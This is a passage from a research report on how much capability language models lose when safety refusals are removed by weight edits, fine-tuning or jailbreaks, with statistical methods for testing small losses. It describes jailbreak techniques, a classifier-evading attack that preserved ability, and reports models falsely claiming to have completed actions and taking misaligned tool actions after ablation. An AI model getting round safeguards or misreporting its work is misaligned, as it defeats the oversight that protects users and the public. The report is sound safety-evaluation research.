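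They also asked the models to judge harmful requests without answering them. After ablation, Llama's judgments stayed close to the original model's, while Qwen's became somewhat worse. At least in Llama, ablation seems to have removed the tendency to refuse without removing much of the ability to recognize harm.

### Recovering the score by brief retraining

Another way to look for a hidden ability is to retrain the edited model briefly on a few examples. If the score recovers quickly and the examples don't contain the answers, the training probably brought out knowledge the model already had.

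Kabir and Tiganj tried this with questions about things that don't exist. They measured false acceptance, the share of such questions for which a model makes up an answer. The last column shows the reinforcement-learning models after 50 more training steps in which they were rewarded for admitting that they couldn't fulfill a request.

| Model | Original | After ablation | After reinforcement learning | After retraining |
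|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.608 | 0.755 | 0.988 | 0.788 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.160 | 0.125 | 0.970 | 0.020 |

The retraining used only 16 prompts, far too few to teach a model which people, places and products exist. Llama's recovery is therefore good evidence that it could still tell when something was unfamiliar. But its final rate was well below the original model's 0.160, so the retraining did more than restore the earlier behavior. The model may have become too ready to say no, which could be tested by asking it about real but obscure things. Qwen recovered only about half of what it had lost, which could mean either that the ability was partly lost or that the model needed more training. No repeated training runs are reported for either model.

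Longer retraining is more likely to teach the ability again from scratch. A useful control is to give the same training to a model that never had the ability. If that model learns just as fast, the edited model's recovery is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

### Comparing free answers with fixed choices

A model that picks the true answer from a list but states a falsehood when writing freely still has the knowledge but uses it differently in the two formats. Comparing the model's accuracy in both formats before and after an edit can show whether the gap has grown. But someone has to judge the free-form answers, and longer answers have more chances to include something false. The evaluator should therefore compare answers of similar length and count non-answers separately.

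Halloran's results on free writing suggest that ablation doesn't make models more inclined to invent things in general. Six models summarized 150 long dialogues, and a summary counted as a hallucination if it contradicted or went beyond the dialogue. After ablation, the hallucination rate fell by 1.7 points on average, while errors on TruthfulQA rose by 3.6 points. The fall came from one model, and the average for the other five hardly changed. In the summary task, the dialogue supplies the facts, whereas TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats a familiar falsehood, so these results fit a narrower change in how models handle popular misconceptions. Fine-tuning, by contrast, raised the hallucination rate in summaries by 41.2 points.

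Kabir and Tiganj found that ablation lowered Qwen's score on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing hateful statements, from 83.4 to 68.4 percent. Its scores on five tests of science and common sense fell by at most 1.2 points. The edited model may be worse at recognizing hate, or it may just need stronger evidence before it says "hateful". For yes-or-no labels like these, there is a more exact way to test which explanation is right.

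An evaluator can tell a lost ability from a changed disposition by pairing every hateful statement with every harmless one and calculating the share of pairs in which the model gives the hateful statement a higher probability of the label "hateful". This share doesn't depend on the model's threshold for calling a statement hateful. If the share stays at 0.92 while accuracy falls, the threshold has moved. If it drops to 0.75, the model has become worse at telling the statements apart.

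### Changes in honesty and alignment

Some side effects have little to do with ability. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) tested how models with access to tools acted when they found documents suggesting wrongdoing in an organization. Before ablation, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model contacted outsiders in 27.5 percent of cases; afterwards, it almost never did. Other unwanted actions, including leaking and tampering with data, became 46 percent less common in a Gemma model and 22 percent less common in the Mistral model. But misaligned behavior became 40 percent more common in a Llama model and 22 percent more common in a Qwen programming model. Ablation seems to change more than refusal when models act with tools, although Arditi and colleagues had suggested from preliminary experiments that other behavior stayed the same.

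Not all such changes are bad. In the study of criminal courts, the share of case summaries that toned down or left out details of the offense fell from 12.3 to 3.7 percent after ablation, and a judge would presumably prefer the fuller summaries.

Models that never learned to refuse offer another comparison. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested a helpful-only GPT-4o on 44 prompts that might draw out malicious, illegal or unethical answers. Its misalignment score was 7 percent because it failed in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general malice. Since this model never had safety training, the score can't measure the effect of removing it. The result does show that a model built to answer everything can behave badly in ways an ability test would miss.

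A helpful-only model may also react differently to later training than a safety-trained one. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues rewarded models for incorrect answers, a helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. They saw no such difference when they fine-tuned helpful-only and safety-trained versions of GPT-4o on incorrect answers.

### Whether "harmless" should cover these changes

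There is a good case that a claim of harmless removal should cover honesty and alignment. Most readers of such a claim will assume that the model otherwise behaves as it did before, and a model that invents more answers is less useful even if it is still able to give better ones. *Ablating Safety* (2026) is similarly strict. It argues that fewer refusals alone support only a "surface-removal claim" and that spillover into other behavior changes how to interpret a result.

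The objection is that the claim would become almost impossible to test, because nobody can list every disposition a model has and people disagree about which changes are harmful. Some might welcome a model that no longer contacts outsiders on its own initiative, for example. Other changes follow directly from the intended one, since a model that answers every request will also answer some that it should have handled with care.

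It seems best to use "harmless" only for effects on abilities, as defined earlier, and to report changes in named dispositions separately. For example, a report might state that an edited model lost no more than 2 points on any ability test but made up answers about nonexistent things 15 points more often. Someone estimating what a misuser could do with the model would rely mainly on the first figure, while someone planning to use the model at work would need both.

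A company using the model as a stand-in also needs to measure both ability and disposition, because a disposition can lower the result of a capability test. Some of the models that Kabir and Tiganj trained to comply claimed to have completed actions for which they had no tools. An agent that falsely claims to have completed a step partway through a long task will fail the task, even if it could have completed every step.

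## Measuring ability on the tasks the model used to refuse

Most tests so far use tasks the original model was willing to do. Someone misusing the model cares about the tasks it refused, and an edited model that still solves school mathematics may or may not give sound answers on those tasks. The original model provides no baseline for them because it refuses. The answers are also hard to grade, because few people can judge whether a weapon design would work, a judge model may lack that expertise, and publishing an answer key would be dangerous.

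Researchers therefore use proxies, which are tasks that resemble the refused ones in some way but have answers that can safely be checked.

### Answers that comply but do not help

Early evidence that jailbroken models lose ability came from more careful grading. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into another language got past GPT-4's refusals 43 percent of the time. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They went on to assemble 313 forbidden requests and scored each answer by

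score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and a judge model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that complies but is rated only 0.25 for specificity and 0.50 for convincingness scores 0.375, whereas a method that only counts refusals would give it the maximum score.

The paper compared several grading methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Grading answers by searching for stock refusal phrases overstated the success of jailbreaks by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new score overstated it by 0.01.

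A low score can still come from reluctance, so they also ran two experiments in which reluctance was not a factor. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, an open model that its makers had already trained not to refuse. The jailbreaks that made ordinary models most willing to answer tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. In the other, GPT-4o answered 171 harmless MMLU questions wrapped in the same jailbreaks and showed the same tendency. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the trend across jailbreaks is better evidence than any single jailbreak's result.

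However, the score is higher for answers that sound convincing, and a fluent answer can sound very convincing even if one quantity is wrong. Testing whether answers are correct requires questions with known solutions.

### Teaching a model to refuse mathematics

Nikolić and colleagues found a way to have both a baseline and an answer key. Instead of trying to grade harmful requests, they took questions that are easy to grade and made models refuse them. The method has four steps:

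1. Measure the accuracy of a model that answers the questions willingly.
2. Make the model refuse them, either with a standing instruction or by fine-tuning it on refusals.
3. Bypass the refusal.
4. Grade the answers and compare the accuracy with that in step 1.

The researchers used 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, harder competition problems, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. After being fine-tuned to refuse mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B refused 95.5 percent of the school problems. The researchers also tested whether this kind of training had damaged the models' other abilities. A smaller Llama model trained to refuse mathematics scored 84.6 percent on questions about social science and the humanities, compared with 83.6 percent before the training.

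The jailbreak tax is the fraction of the baseline accuracy that the model loses:

tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 percent of the school problems. The most damaging attack had a tax of 91 percent, so accuracy fell to 93.9 × (1 − 0.91), or about 8.5 percent.

The tax varied greatly between kinds of attack. The heaviest losses came from attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request. Some of that loss may come from the rewriting rather than the target model's reasoning, because a problem can't be solved if the rewrite drops a number it needs. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also tested a version that told the second model to leave the question unchanged. Countering the standing instruction with another instruction caused no measurable loss, filling the prompt with example exchanges caused little,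 and fine-tuning the refusal away had a tax close to zero.

The attacks that reduced accuracy only slightly show that the model still had the ability when it refused, so the large losses came from the other attacks themselves. The fine-tuning result needs a qualification because the training used ordinary questions with proper answers from the refused subject, which may have refreshed the skill being tested. An evaluator could check this by giving the same fine-tuning to the model that never learned to refuse. If that model's accuracy rises above the baseline, fine-tuning may be hiding a loss in the attacked model.

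The design can easily be applied to direct weight edits such as refusal-direction ablation, though none of the eight attacks was one. The evaluator would teach a model to refuse mathematics, apply the edit, and compare the edited model with the model before it was taught to refuse. A recently taught refusal on a single subject may not be as deeply embedded as real safety training. If it is easier to remove, the test will underestimate the capability lost when real safety training is removed.

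### Harmful-sounding problems and their benign twins

To trigger a model's existing safety training, Nikolić and colleagues reworded school math problems so that they seemed to concern weapons or crime, without changing the numbers or the solution. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8 percent of the resulting set, EvilMath.

Rewording a problem can make it harder by garbling it or making it strange. Each harmful-sounding problem in EvilMath therefore has a benign version that replaces the bombs with unicorns or magic potions. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1 percent of the ordinary school problems but only 52.0 percent of the unicorn versions. An evaluator who compared jailbroken answers on EvilMath with scores on the ordinary problems could have mistakenly attributed that 43-point drop to the jailbreak.

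Nikolić and colleagues kept a harmful-sounding problem only if the target model had solved its harmless twin. This removes garbled problems, but anyone who copies the filter has to run the twins again to get a baseline. Suppose a model solves each twin with a probability of 0.8. It solved all the twins that passed the filter, but would solve only about 80 percent of them on a second run. If the baseline were set at 100 percent, a jailbreak that didn't reduce the model's ability would appear to have a tax of about 20 percent.

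In one of their examples of a lost ability, the model correctly calculated from the benign twin that one worker earned 20 kilograms of cargo more than another after 20 shipments. Given the harmful-sounding version and a jailbreak, it wrote a detailed solution but spread the shipments over the worker's successive pay rates for no reason and got 7 kilograms.

Benign twins of harmful tasks can also be used to test agents. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 malicious tasks for agents with simulated tools, each with a benign twin on the same topic. Software checks most of the results against fixed conditions, such as whether the agent wrote to the right address, and a judge model assesses only narrow points. In one comparison, jailbroken agents scored 81.9 percent on the harmful tasks they did not refuse and 82.0 percent on benign ones. In another, they scored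 84.2 and 89.9 percent. These losses are small, but they were measured with a single jailbreak template, and Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the tasks as relatively easy, so the test could miss a good deal of damage.

*SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, uses benign twins to rule out inability as an explanation for what agents do on harmful tasks. Most of the models completed more than 90 percent of the twins. A low rate of harmful actions can result from an agent getting stuck rather than from safety behavior. One configuration of GPT-6.1 Sol carried out the harmful action in 0.2 percent of runs, but in 93 percent of runs it looped until it ran out of steps.

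### Questions that stay unanswered

Nikolić and colleagues calculate accuracy under a jailbreak only over the questions the model answered, so that a jailbreak that leaves many refusals in place is not mistaken for one that reduces the model's ability. As in benchmarks with refused questions, the answered questions may be easier or harder than the rest, which can bias the measured tax in either direction.

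Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, of which a willing model gets 90 percent right, and 50 hard ones, of which it gets 30 percent right. Its baseline is 60 percent. Now suppose that a jailbreak does no damage but works on only 40 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones. The model gets 36 + 3 = 39 of these 50 right, or 78 percent, so

tax = (60 − 78)/60 = −30 percent.

The jailbreak appears to have made the model more capable. If it had instead worked on 10 easy questions and 40 hard ones, the model would have got 21 right, or 42 percent, and the tax would have been +30 percent. Taking the baseline from the same 50 questions fixes this, giving a tax of zero in both cases.

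The bias can be large when an attack seldom works. In the simplest experiment by Nikolić and colleagues, most attacks got answers to fewer than half of the school problems. Answers in the wrong format also did not count as successes, so if a jailbreak reduced some answers to gibberish, those answers would have lowered its success rate without changing its tax.

Refusals also make models hard to compare in real evaluations. In April 2026, SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risk, examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 64.7 percent on questions about dangerous human pathogens and refused almost none. Anthropic's Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered, but it refused over 90 percent of the test, so we can't tell from these scores which model knows more.

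SecureBio also found that on protein-design tasks, the GPT-5.5 version sometimes declined to help and then did part or all of the work, presenting it as a safer alternative. On several tasks, its accuracy was higher than the share of runs without a refusal. Excluding every run that contains a refusal would discard evidence of ability, so evaluators should record refusals and correctness separately.

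### Smaller losses in newer models

Zhu and colleagues measured the tax on much stronger models. They tested five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which disguise the text with a cipher. They ran the strongest model, Opus 4.6, both normally and at its maximum thinking effort. The questions came from five multiple-choice science benchmarks, mostly in biology. Because the questions were harmless, the baseline was the score without a jailbreak.

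The score for each combination of model, benchmark and jailbreak was the best result from ten prompting strategies, and the baseline score was chosen the same way. A determined misuser would also try several prompts. No single strategy was best in more than about 20 percent of cases, and using only one would have understated the retained ability by several points for most jailbreaks.

The table shows the percentage of baseline accuracy that four of the six configurations lost, averaged over the jailbreaks. The benchmarks are ordered by how much reasoning helps, from least to most.

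| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology | 33.0 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Laboratory protocols | 30.2 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Practical virology | 31.7 | 20.7 | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| DNA cloning | 31.1 | 27.4 | 17.3 | 24.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39.5 | 23.7 | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| Average | 33.1 | 18.6 | 11.4 | 7.7 |

The average loss falls from 33.1 percent for the weakest model to 7.7 percent for the strongest configuration, and most of the 7.7 comes from one benchmark, DNA cloning. Maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's baseline on that benchmark from 75.8 to 97.0 percent, and the jailbreaks reduced the average to 73.2, erasing that gain. On the other four benchmarks, the average loss was 3.5 percent. The cloning test is small, though. Its baseline scores are consistent with 33 questions, so each question is worth about 3 points.

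Ciphers explain much of the trend, because a model has to decode a disguised question before it can answer it, and stronger models decode better. In a sample of transcripts from three of the models, decoding success correlated with accuracy at 0.79. Attacks without ciphers stopped reducing accuracy much at a lower level of model capability, and their losses were mostly in single digits for every model above Haiku 4.5. Losses also tended to grow with the amount of text a jailbreak added, both for ciphers and for other attacks.

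Agentic work is the exception to the good retention of ability. In a preliminary experiment on 30 biology research tasks, jailbreaks cut performance by 40 percent. The model scored 58.6 percent without a jailbreak, so a 40 percent loss leaves about 35 percent. Losses from the nine jailbreaks ranged from 1.7 to 75.6 percent. Zhu and colleagues had adapted the jailbreaks fairly crudely from single questions to long tasks. When the attack used a cipher, the agent kept to it in only 28 to 77 percent of its turns, so a monitor would have seen much of the work in plain text. The 40 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the loss from a realistic attack or the smallest loss a skilled attacker could achieve.

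### Why the two studies disagree

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost about as much ability as smaller ones, and that the loss was no greater on harder mathematics. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lost less, and that models tended to lose more on tasks that depend on reasoning. The two studies differ in nearly every design choice that could affect these results.

| | Nikolić and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
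|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 in three sizes; Claude 3.5 Haiku | Five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
| Test questions | Refused by the model until the attack | Harmless and normally answered |
| Attacks | Eight, including rewriting, translation and fine-tuning | 28 fixed templates, mostly ciphers |
| Prompting | One required answer format | Best of ten strategies |
| Scoring | Answered questions only | All questions |
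| Meaning of "harder" | Higher level of competition mathematics | Larger gain from reasoning before answering |

The choice of attacks is probably the main reason for the disagreement about stronger models. A cipher can be decoded, so a more capable model recovers more of the question. But when a second model rewrites a question and distorts it, the target model can't recover the lost information, however capable it is. Ciphers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the other attacks also reduced capability much less in the next model up from Haiku 4.5 than in Haiku 4.5 itself.

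The range of models may matter too. Llama 3.1 405B is far larger than the 8B version, but both date from 2024 and neither was built to reason at length before answering. If losses shrink only above a certain level of ability, all the models that Nikolić and colleagues tested could be below that level. Best-of-ten prompting would widen the gap further, because the stronger Claude models benefited from elaborate instructions while the weaker ones often did best with a plain question.

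The most damaging attack ruined nearly every solution to the easy problems, so its relative loss of accuracy couldn't rise much with difficulty. It left Llama 3.1 70B with 8.5 percent accuracy on school problems. On the hardest competition problems, it reduced the model's baseline accuracy of 44.5 percent by more than four-fifths, to less than 9 percent. This limit doesn't explain why the milder attacks also showed no clear trend with difficulty.

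"Harder" also means different things in the two studies. School mathematics already takes several steps, so all the mathematics may belong at the reasoning-heavy end of the scale that Zhu and colleagues used. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model they tested, fits the earlier result quite well. It lost about a third of its accuracy on every benchmark, and the rank correlation between its losses and how much each benchmark depends on reasoning was only 0.30, compared with 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 and the two Opus models. The pattern in those three models agrees with the losses on long reasoning after weight edits, but it comes from only five benchmarks.

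Running the same attacks on both sets of models, with the same scoring, would settle most of the disagreement between the studies. They agree that the capability loss depends heavily on the attack and that some attacks cause almost none, which matters more for estimating risk than the points still in dispute.

### Developers' own refusal-free models

Developers can give the same test to the released model and to a version that does not refuse, a comparison that outsiders can only approximate. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains one of the few published examples. SecureBio tested both versions of GPT-5 Thinking and of the older o3 on biology questions. Refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so the released models' scores are a real baseline. Scores are in percent.

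| Test | GPT-5 Thinking, released | GPT-5 Thinking, helpful-only | o3, released | o3, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text only | 46.0 | 40.6 | 44.8 | 40.4 |
| Human pathogens | 53.7 | 42.9 | 58.3 | 46.0 |
| Molecular biology | 48.0 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 41.1 |
| Rare expert knowledge | 47.6 | 46.6 | 44.1 | 47.3 |

The helpful-only version scored lower than the released version in six of the eight comparisons. On human pathogens, the subject most relevant to misuse, both helpful-only models scored about a fifth lower.

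Removing refusals may not account for the whole gap. The two versions of GPT-5 Thinking come from different points in development, dated 13 days apart, and a helpful-only model is trained separately, in a process that may have been less thorough in other ways. The cause hardly matters to a company that uses such a model as a stand-in, because the stand-in's scores are too low either way.

The gap between the two versions matters most on tasks where only one of them can be scored. The released GPT-5 Thinking refused every prompt on SecureBio's agentic and long-form tests, so only the helpful-only version's ability could be measured. An evaluator can estimate a correction from tests that both versions answer. If the helpful-only version gets 80 percent of the released model's score on human pathogens, and scores 40 percent on a task the released model refuses, the released model's true level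 on that task could be nearer 40/0.8 = 50 percent. This assumes the same proportional loss on both tasks, which may be false, but assuming no loss is harder to defend.

Later reports often give only half of the comparison. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the launch version refused a task about screening DNA orders, while a version without refusals or filters set a new record on it. This shows how much ability a refusal can hide, but not whether removing refusals made the model less capable. When OpenAI measured the hacking skills of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it switched off the production safeguards and compared the results with those of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison shows how far the models have advanced, but doesn't estimate how much capability, if any, is lost by removing safety behavior.

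### Relying on the loss in a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use or release. A developer could cite the jailbreak tax in a safety case, arguing that even if an attack gets past the safeguards, the model will be too impaired to give dangerous help.

Suppose that a model scores 70 on a test where 60 would be worrying, and that jailbreaks lower its score by 20 percent on average. The average jailbroken score is 56, which is below the worrying level, but a misuser can choose the working jailbreak that lowers the score least. If that jailbreak lowers it by 2 percent, the relevant score is 68.6.

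The gap between the average attack and the best one can be very large. Most of the 37 jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues tested scored poorly on their own. But when the researchers took the best answer to each request across all 37, three ordinary safety-trained models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1. These scores somewhat overstate the danger, because a misuser without expertise can't always tell which of the 37 answers is best.

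A better version of the developer's argument holds that an attack has to both get past the safeguards and preserve ability, and that few attacks can do both. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful biology requests and the classifier that screens conversations with Claude. The argument held for most of their jailbreaks. The classifier stopped nearly everything that most of them produced, and the complex ciphers that got through reduced the model's ability by roughly a third. However, one automated attack evaded the classifier 92 to 100 percent of the time and reduced ability by less than 5 percent on all three of the protected models. The ability loss also did not grow as the search for ways around the classifier went on. Among 135 variants of the attack, the correlation between how well a variant evaded the classifier and how much it reduced ability was close to zero.

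A trade-off between evasion and ability therefore holds only for the attacks known at the time, and a single new attack can end it. This is the main reason Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on degradation in safety cases for frontier models. They would allow a discount for degradation only after tests of the specific model, jailbreak and task. Their evidence is limited because they studied one family of models, used harmless questions, and assumed that the losses would be similar on harmful ones. But a developer who wants to claim the discount has to show that the loss is real, so uncertainty about its size doesn't support the claim.

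The case for any discount is even weaker for open-weight models. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, which caused almost no loss of capability in the experiments on mathematics and biology. The developer also can't withdraw the weights when someone finds a method that reduces capability less.

The developer of a closed model could justify a small discount by measuring the capability loss under every known attack that gets past the current safeguards, then using the smallest loss found. The tests would need skillful prompting and tasks as long as the dangerous ones, and the developer would have to repeat them for each new model and each new attack. On the agentic biology tasks, this rule would have allowed a discount of at most 1.7 percent, although the average loss was 40 percent.

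## Showing that a loss is small enough: error bars, margins and repeated runs

Every benchmark score comes from a sample of questions, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. Young treats capability changes of 1 or 2 points as within noise. That is a good reason not to report such a change as damage, but the edit may still have done damage, because a test this noisy can't rule out a 2-point loss.

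A result of "no significant difference" does not show that an edit is harmless, though people often treat it that way. A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if both models were equally good, and on a small test even a real loss often produces unsurprising results. If an edit truly lowers accuracy by 5 points and changes 10 percent of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse, a test with 100 questions will miss the loss about two times in three. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) calculate in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* that, at this rate of changed answers, the smallest difference a test can reliably detect is about 9 points with 100 questions and about 4 points with 500.

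### A worked example

Suppose that the original model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. The edited model loses 50 of those and gains 40 that the original got wrong, so it scores 690. With L answers lost and G gained on n questions,

change = (G − L)/n = (40 − 50)/1,000 = −1.0 point.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 90 flips. If the edit does no harm on balance, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the test asks whether L and G are further apart than chance would explain:

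χ² = (L − G)²/(L + G) = 100/90 = 1.11.

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, prefer an exact one-sided version that treats each flip as a fair coin toss. The chance of at least 50 losses in 90 tosses is 0.17. Neither version shows a significant loss for the edited model.

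An interval is more informative because it shows which losses remain plausible. The standard error of the change is

SE = √[(L + G)/n − ((G − L)/n)²] / √n = √(0.0900 − 0.0001)/√1,000 = 0.95 points,

and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from −2.9 to +0.9. For the question of harm, only the lower end matters. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is −1.0 − 1.645 × 0.95 = −2.6 points, so the data are hard to reconcile with a loss greater than 2.6 points.

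The table repeats the calculation for tests one-tenth and ten times the size, with flips in the same proportions.

| Questions | Lost / gained | 95% interval | Lower bound | Significant change? | Loss under 3 points? | Loss under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 / 4 | −6.9 to +4.9 | −5.9 | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 50 / 40 | −2.9 to +0.9 | −2.6 | No | Shown | Not shown |
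| 10,000 | 500 / 400 | −1.6 to −0.4 | −1.5 | Yes | Shown | Shown |

The score falls by 1.0 point in every row. Someone who treats "not significant" as "harmless" would approve the edit after the smallest test and reject it after the largest, even though only the largest test rules out a 2-point loss. Evaluators using that standard could make approval more likely by asking fewer questions.

Some statistically significant losses are tiny. Kübler and colleagues ran about 25,000 questions on a Llama 8B model that stored some of its intermediate results less precisely. The model lost 0.79 points, with a standard error of 0.19. The loss is almost certainly real and almost certainly smaller than 2 points.

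### Why the two models need the same questions

The standard error above is small because both models answered the same questions. If an evaluator treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the formula becomes

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. For scores of 70 and 69 percent it gives 2.06 points instead of 0.95, and the interval widens to between −5.0 and +3.0. Most of the extra width reflects luck in drawing easy or hard questions, which affects both models alike and cancels in a paired comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the paired calculation a "free" reduction in variance.

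Pairing requires the result for each question, which two published totals don't contain.

The error can also be larger than either formula suggests. Both assume that the questions are independent, but reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller's remedy is to add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

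SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over groups (Σ within group (dᵢ − d̄))²],

where dᵢ is the change on question i (−1, 0 or +1) and d̄ is the average change. For one model's score on DROP, a reading test of this kind, the corrected error was three times the uncorrected one. On a mathematics test with the same problems in several languages, it was nearly twice as large.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

To show that a loss is small, an evaluator has to reverse the burden of proof. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the edit does unacceptable harm and asks whether the data contradict it. The evaluator first fixes a margin m, the largest loss that will still count as harmless, and then tests

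- the starting assumption: true change ≤ −m;
- the claim to establish: true change > −m.

The claim that the loss is smaller than the margin m is supported if the lower bound of the change is above −m. With a bound of −2.6, the edited model in the example passes a 3-point margin and fails a 2-point one. Failing means that 1,000 questions were too few to rule out a loss of more than 2 points, but the true loss may still be smaller.

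An equivalence test also rules out a gain larger than the margin. The standard method is a pair of one-sided tests, one for each direction, which *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) traces to work by Westlake and Schuirmann in the 1980s. Both tests pass at the 5 percent level exactly when the 90 percent interval lies wholly between −m and +m. The example's 90 percent interval runs from −2.6 to +0.6, so it again passes with a margin of 3 points and fails with a margin of 2. A non-inferiority test is enough for the claim that removing refusals did no harm, because a higher score is not a harm, but the stronger claim that the edit left an ability unchanged calls for an equivalence test.

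Drug regulators use these tests to judge whether a new treatment is acceptably close to an existing one. EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, asks for a two-sided 95 percent interval, or equivalently a one-sided 97.5 percent bound, on the acceptable side of the margin. Under that stricter rule, the example's lower bound is −2.9, so it only just passes with a margin of 3 points. Researchers therefore have to fix the confidence level in advance, along with the margin.

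An evaluator who sees a lower bound of −2.6 and then picks a 3-point margin has not tested anything, because any result will pass if the margin is wide enough. A reviewer of *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the activations of models that use tools, suggested a 7-point margin after the main results were known. All five comparisons passed, but the paper labels the result exploratory and notes that nobody had independently shown 7 points to be negligible.

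Margins are rare in the neighboring literature on compression. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None stated a numerical margin in advance or came with question-by-question results for the tasks it covered. Singh also examined 1,707 comparisons in public records. In about 70 percent of the older ones and 78 percent of the newer ones, the data could establish neither a difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

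### How many questions a margin needs

An evaluator can work out the size of the test beforehand from the flip rate f. If the true change is zero, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level will pass 80 percent of the time with

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × f / m².

For a 9 percent flip rate and a 2-point margin, the required number of questions is 6.18 × 0.09/0.0004, or about 1,390. With the 1,000 questions in the example, a truly harmless edit would have had only a 68 percent chance of passing. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the requirement to about 5,560 questions.

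These figures assume the best case, in which the edit causes no loss. If the edit lowers the score by 1 point, the loss is only 1 point below a 2-point margin, and the test again needs about 5,560 questions.

Singh gives the same formula for equivalence tests, but it fits the one-sided test. An equivalence test can fail in two ways, so with 1,390 questions it would pass only about 60 percent of the time. It would need about 1,930 questions to pass 80 percent of the time.

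The table applies the one-sided formula to the typical flip rates that Singh found for compressed models, with a 2-point margin.

| Benchmark | Typical flip rate (%) | Questions needed | Questions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8 | 749 | 198 in the Diamond set |
| IFEval | 5.2 | 800 | 541 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.3 | 827 | 12,032 |
| GSM8K | 7.7 | 1,184 | 1,319 |

The requirement depends on how often answers flip, not on how hard the questions are. Refusal removal may produce different flip rates, so an evaluator should measure them in a pilot run. The MMLU-Pro row is also uncertain because it is based on only five comparisons.

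GPQA Diamond has too few questions to support a 2-point margin, and one year's AIME, with 30 problems, has far too few. At a 9 percent flip rate, if an edited model showed no net change on 30 problems, the lower bound on its change in score would still be about −9 points. Evaluators are therefore least able to show that a loss is small on long reasoning, where the largest losses may be.

Asking each question several times reduces the error if the model's answers vary between attempts. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Each further answer reduces it by less, because the error from having only 198 questions remains. Miller advises against making the model's output less random just to reduce the error, because this changes the behavior being tested.

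Kübler and colleagues suggest saving computation by dropping questions whose results stay the same when an unedited model answers them repeatedly with some randomness. On MMLU-Pro, ten runs let them drop nearly half the questions, and the rest still contained 86 percent of the flips that one kind of compression caused. This shortcut is risky for a non-inferiority claim because an edit could make the model fail some of the dropped questions, and the trimmed test would miss those losses.

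### Testing several benchmarks at once

To claim that a model lost no more than 2 points on any of five benchmarks, an evaluator must test each benchmark separately, and the model must pass all five tests. Each test can keep a 5 percent error rate, with no correction for running five of them. If the claim is false, the true loss is more than 2 points on at least one benchmark, and the model has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that test. Its chance of passing all five is therefore also at most 5 percent.

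A harmless edit will often fail at least one of the five tests. If it has an 80 percent chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it will pass all five only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Raising that to 80 percent requires about a 96 percent chance of passing each test, which at a 9 percent flip rate takes about 2,530 questions per benchmark instead of 1,390.

Searching several benchmarks for a loss, by contrast, requires a correction for multiple comparisons. With five benchmarks and no real change, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" loss at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. With twenty benchmarks it is 64 percent. For five benchmarks, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the p-values are 0.008, 0.02, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.60, only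 the first loss counts as established, because 0.02 is greater than 0.05/4, or 0.0125.

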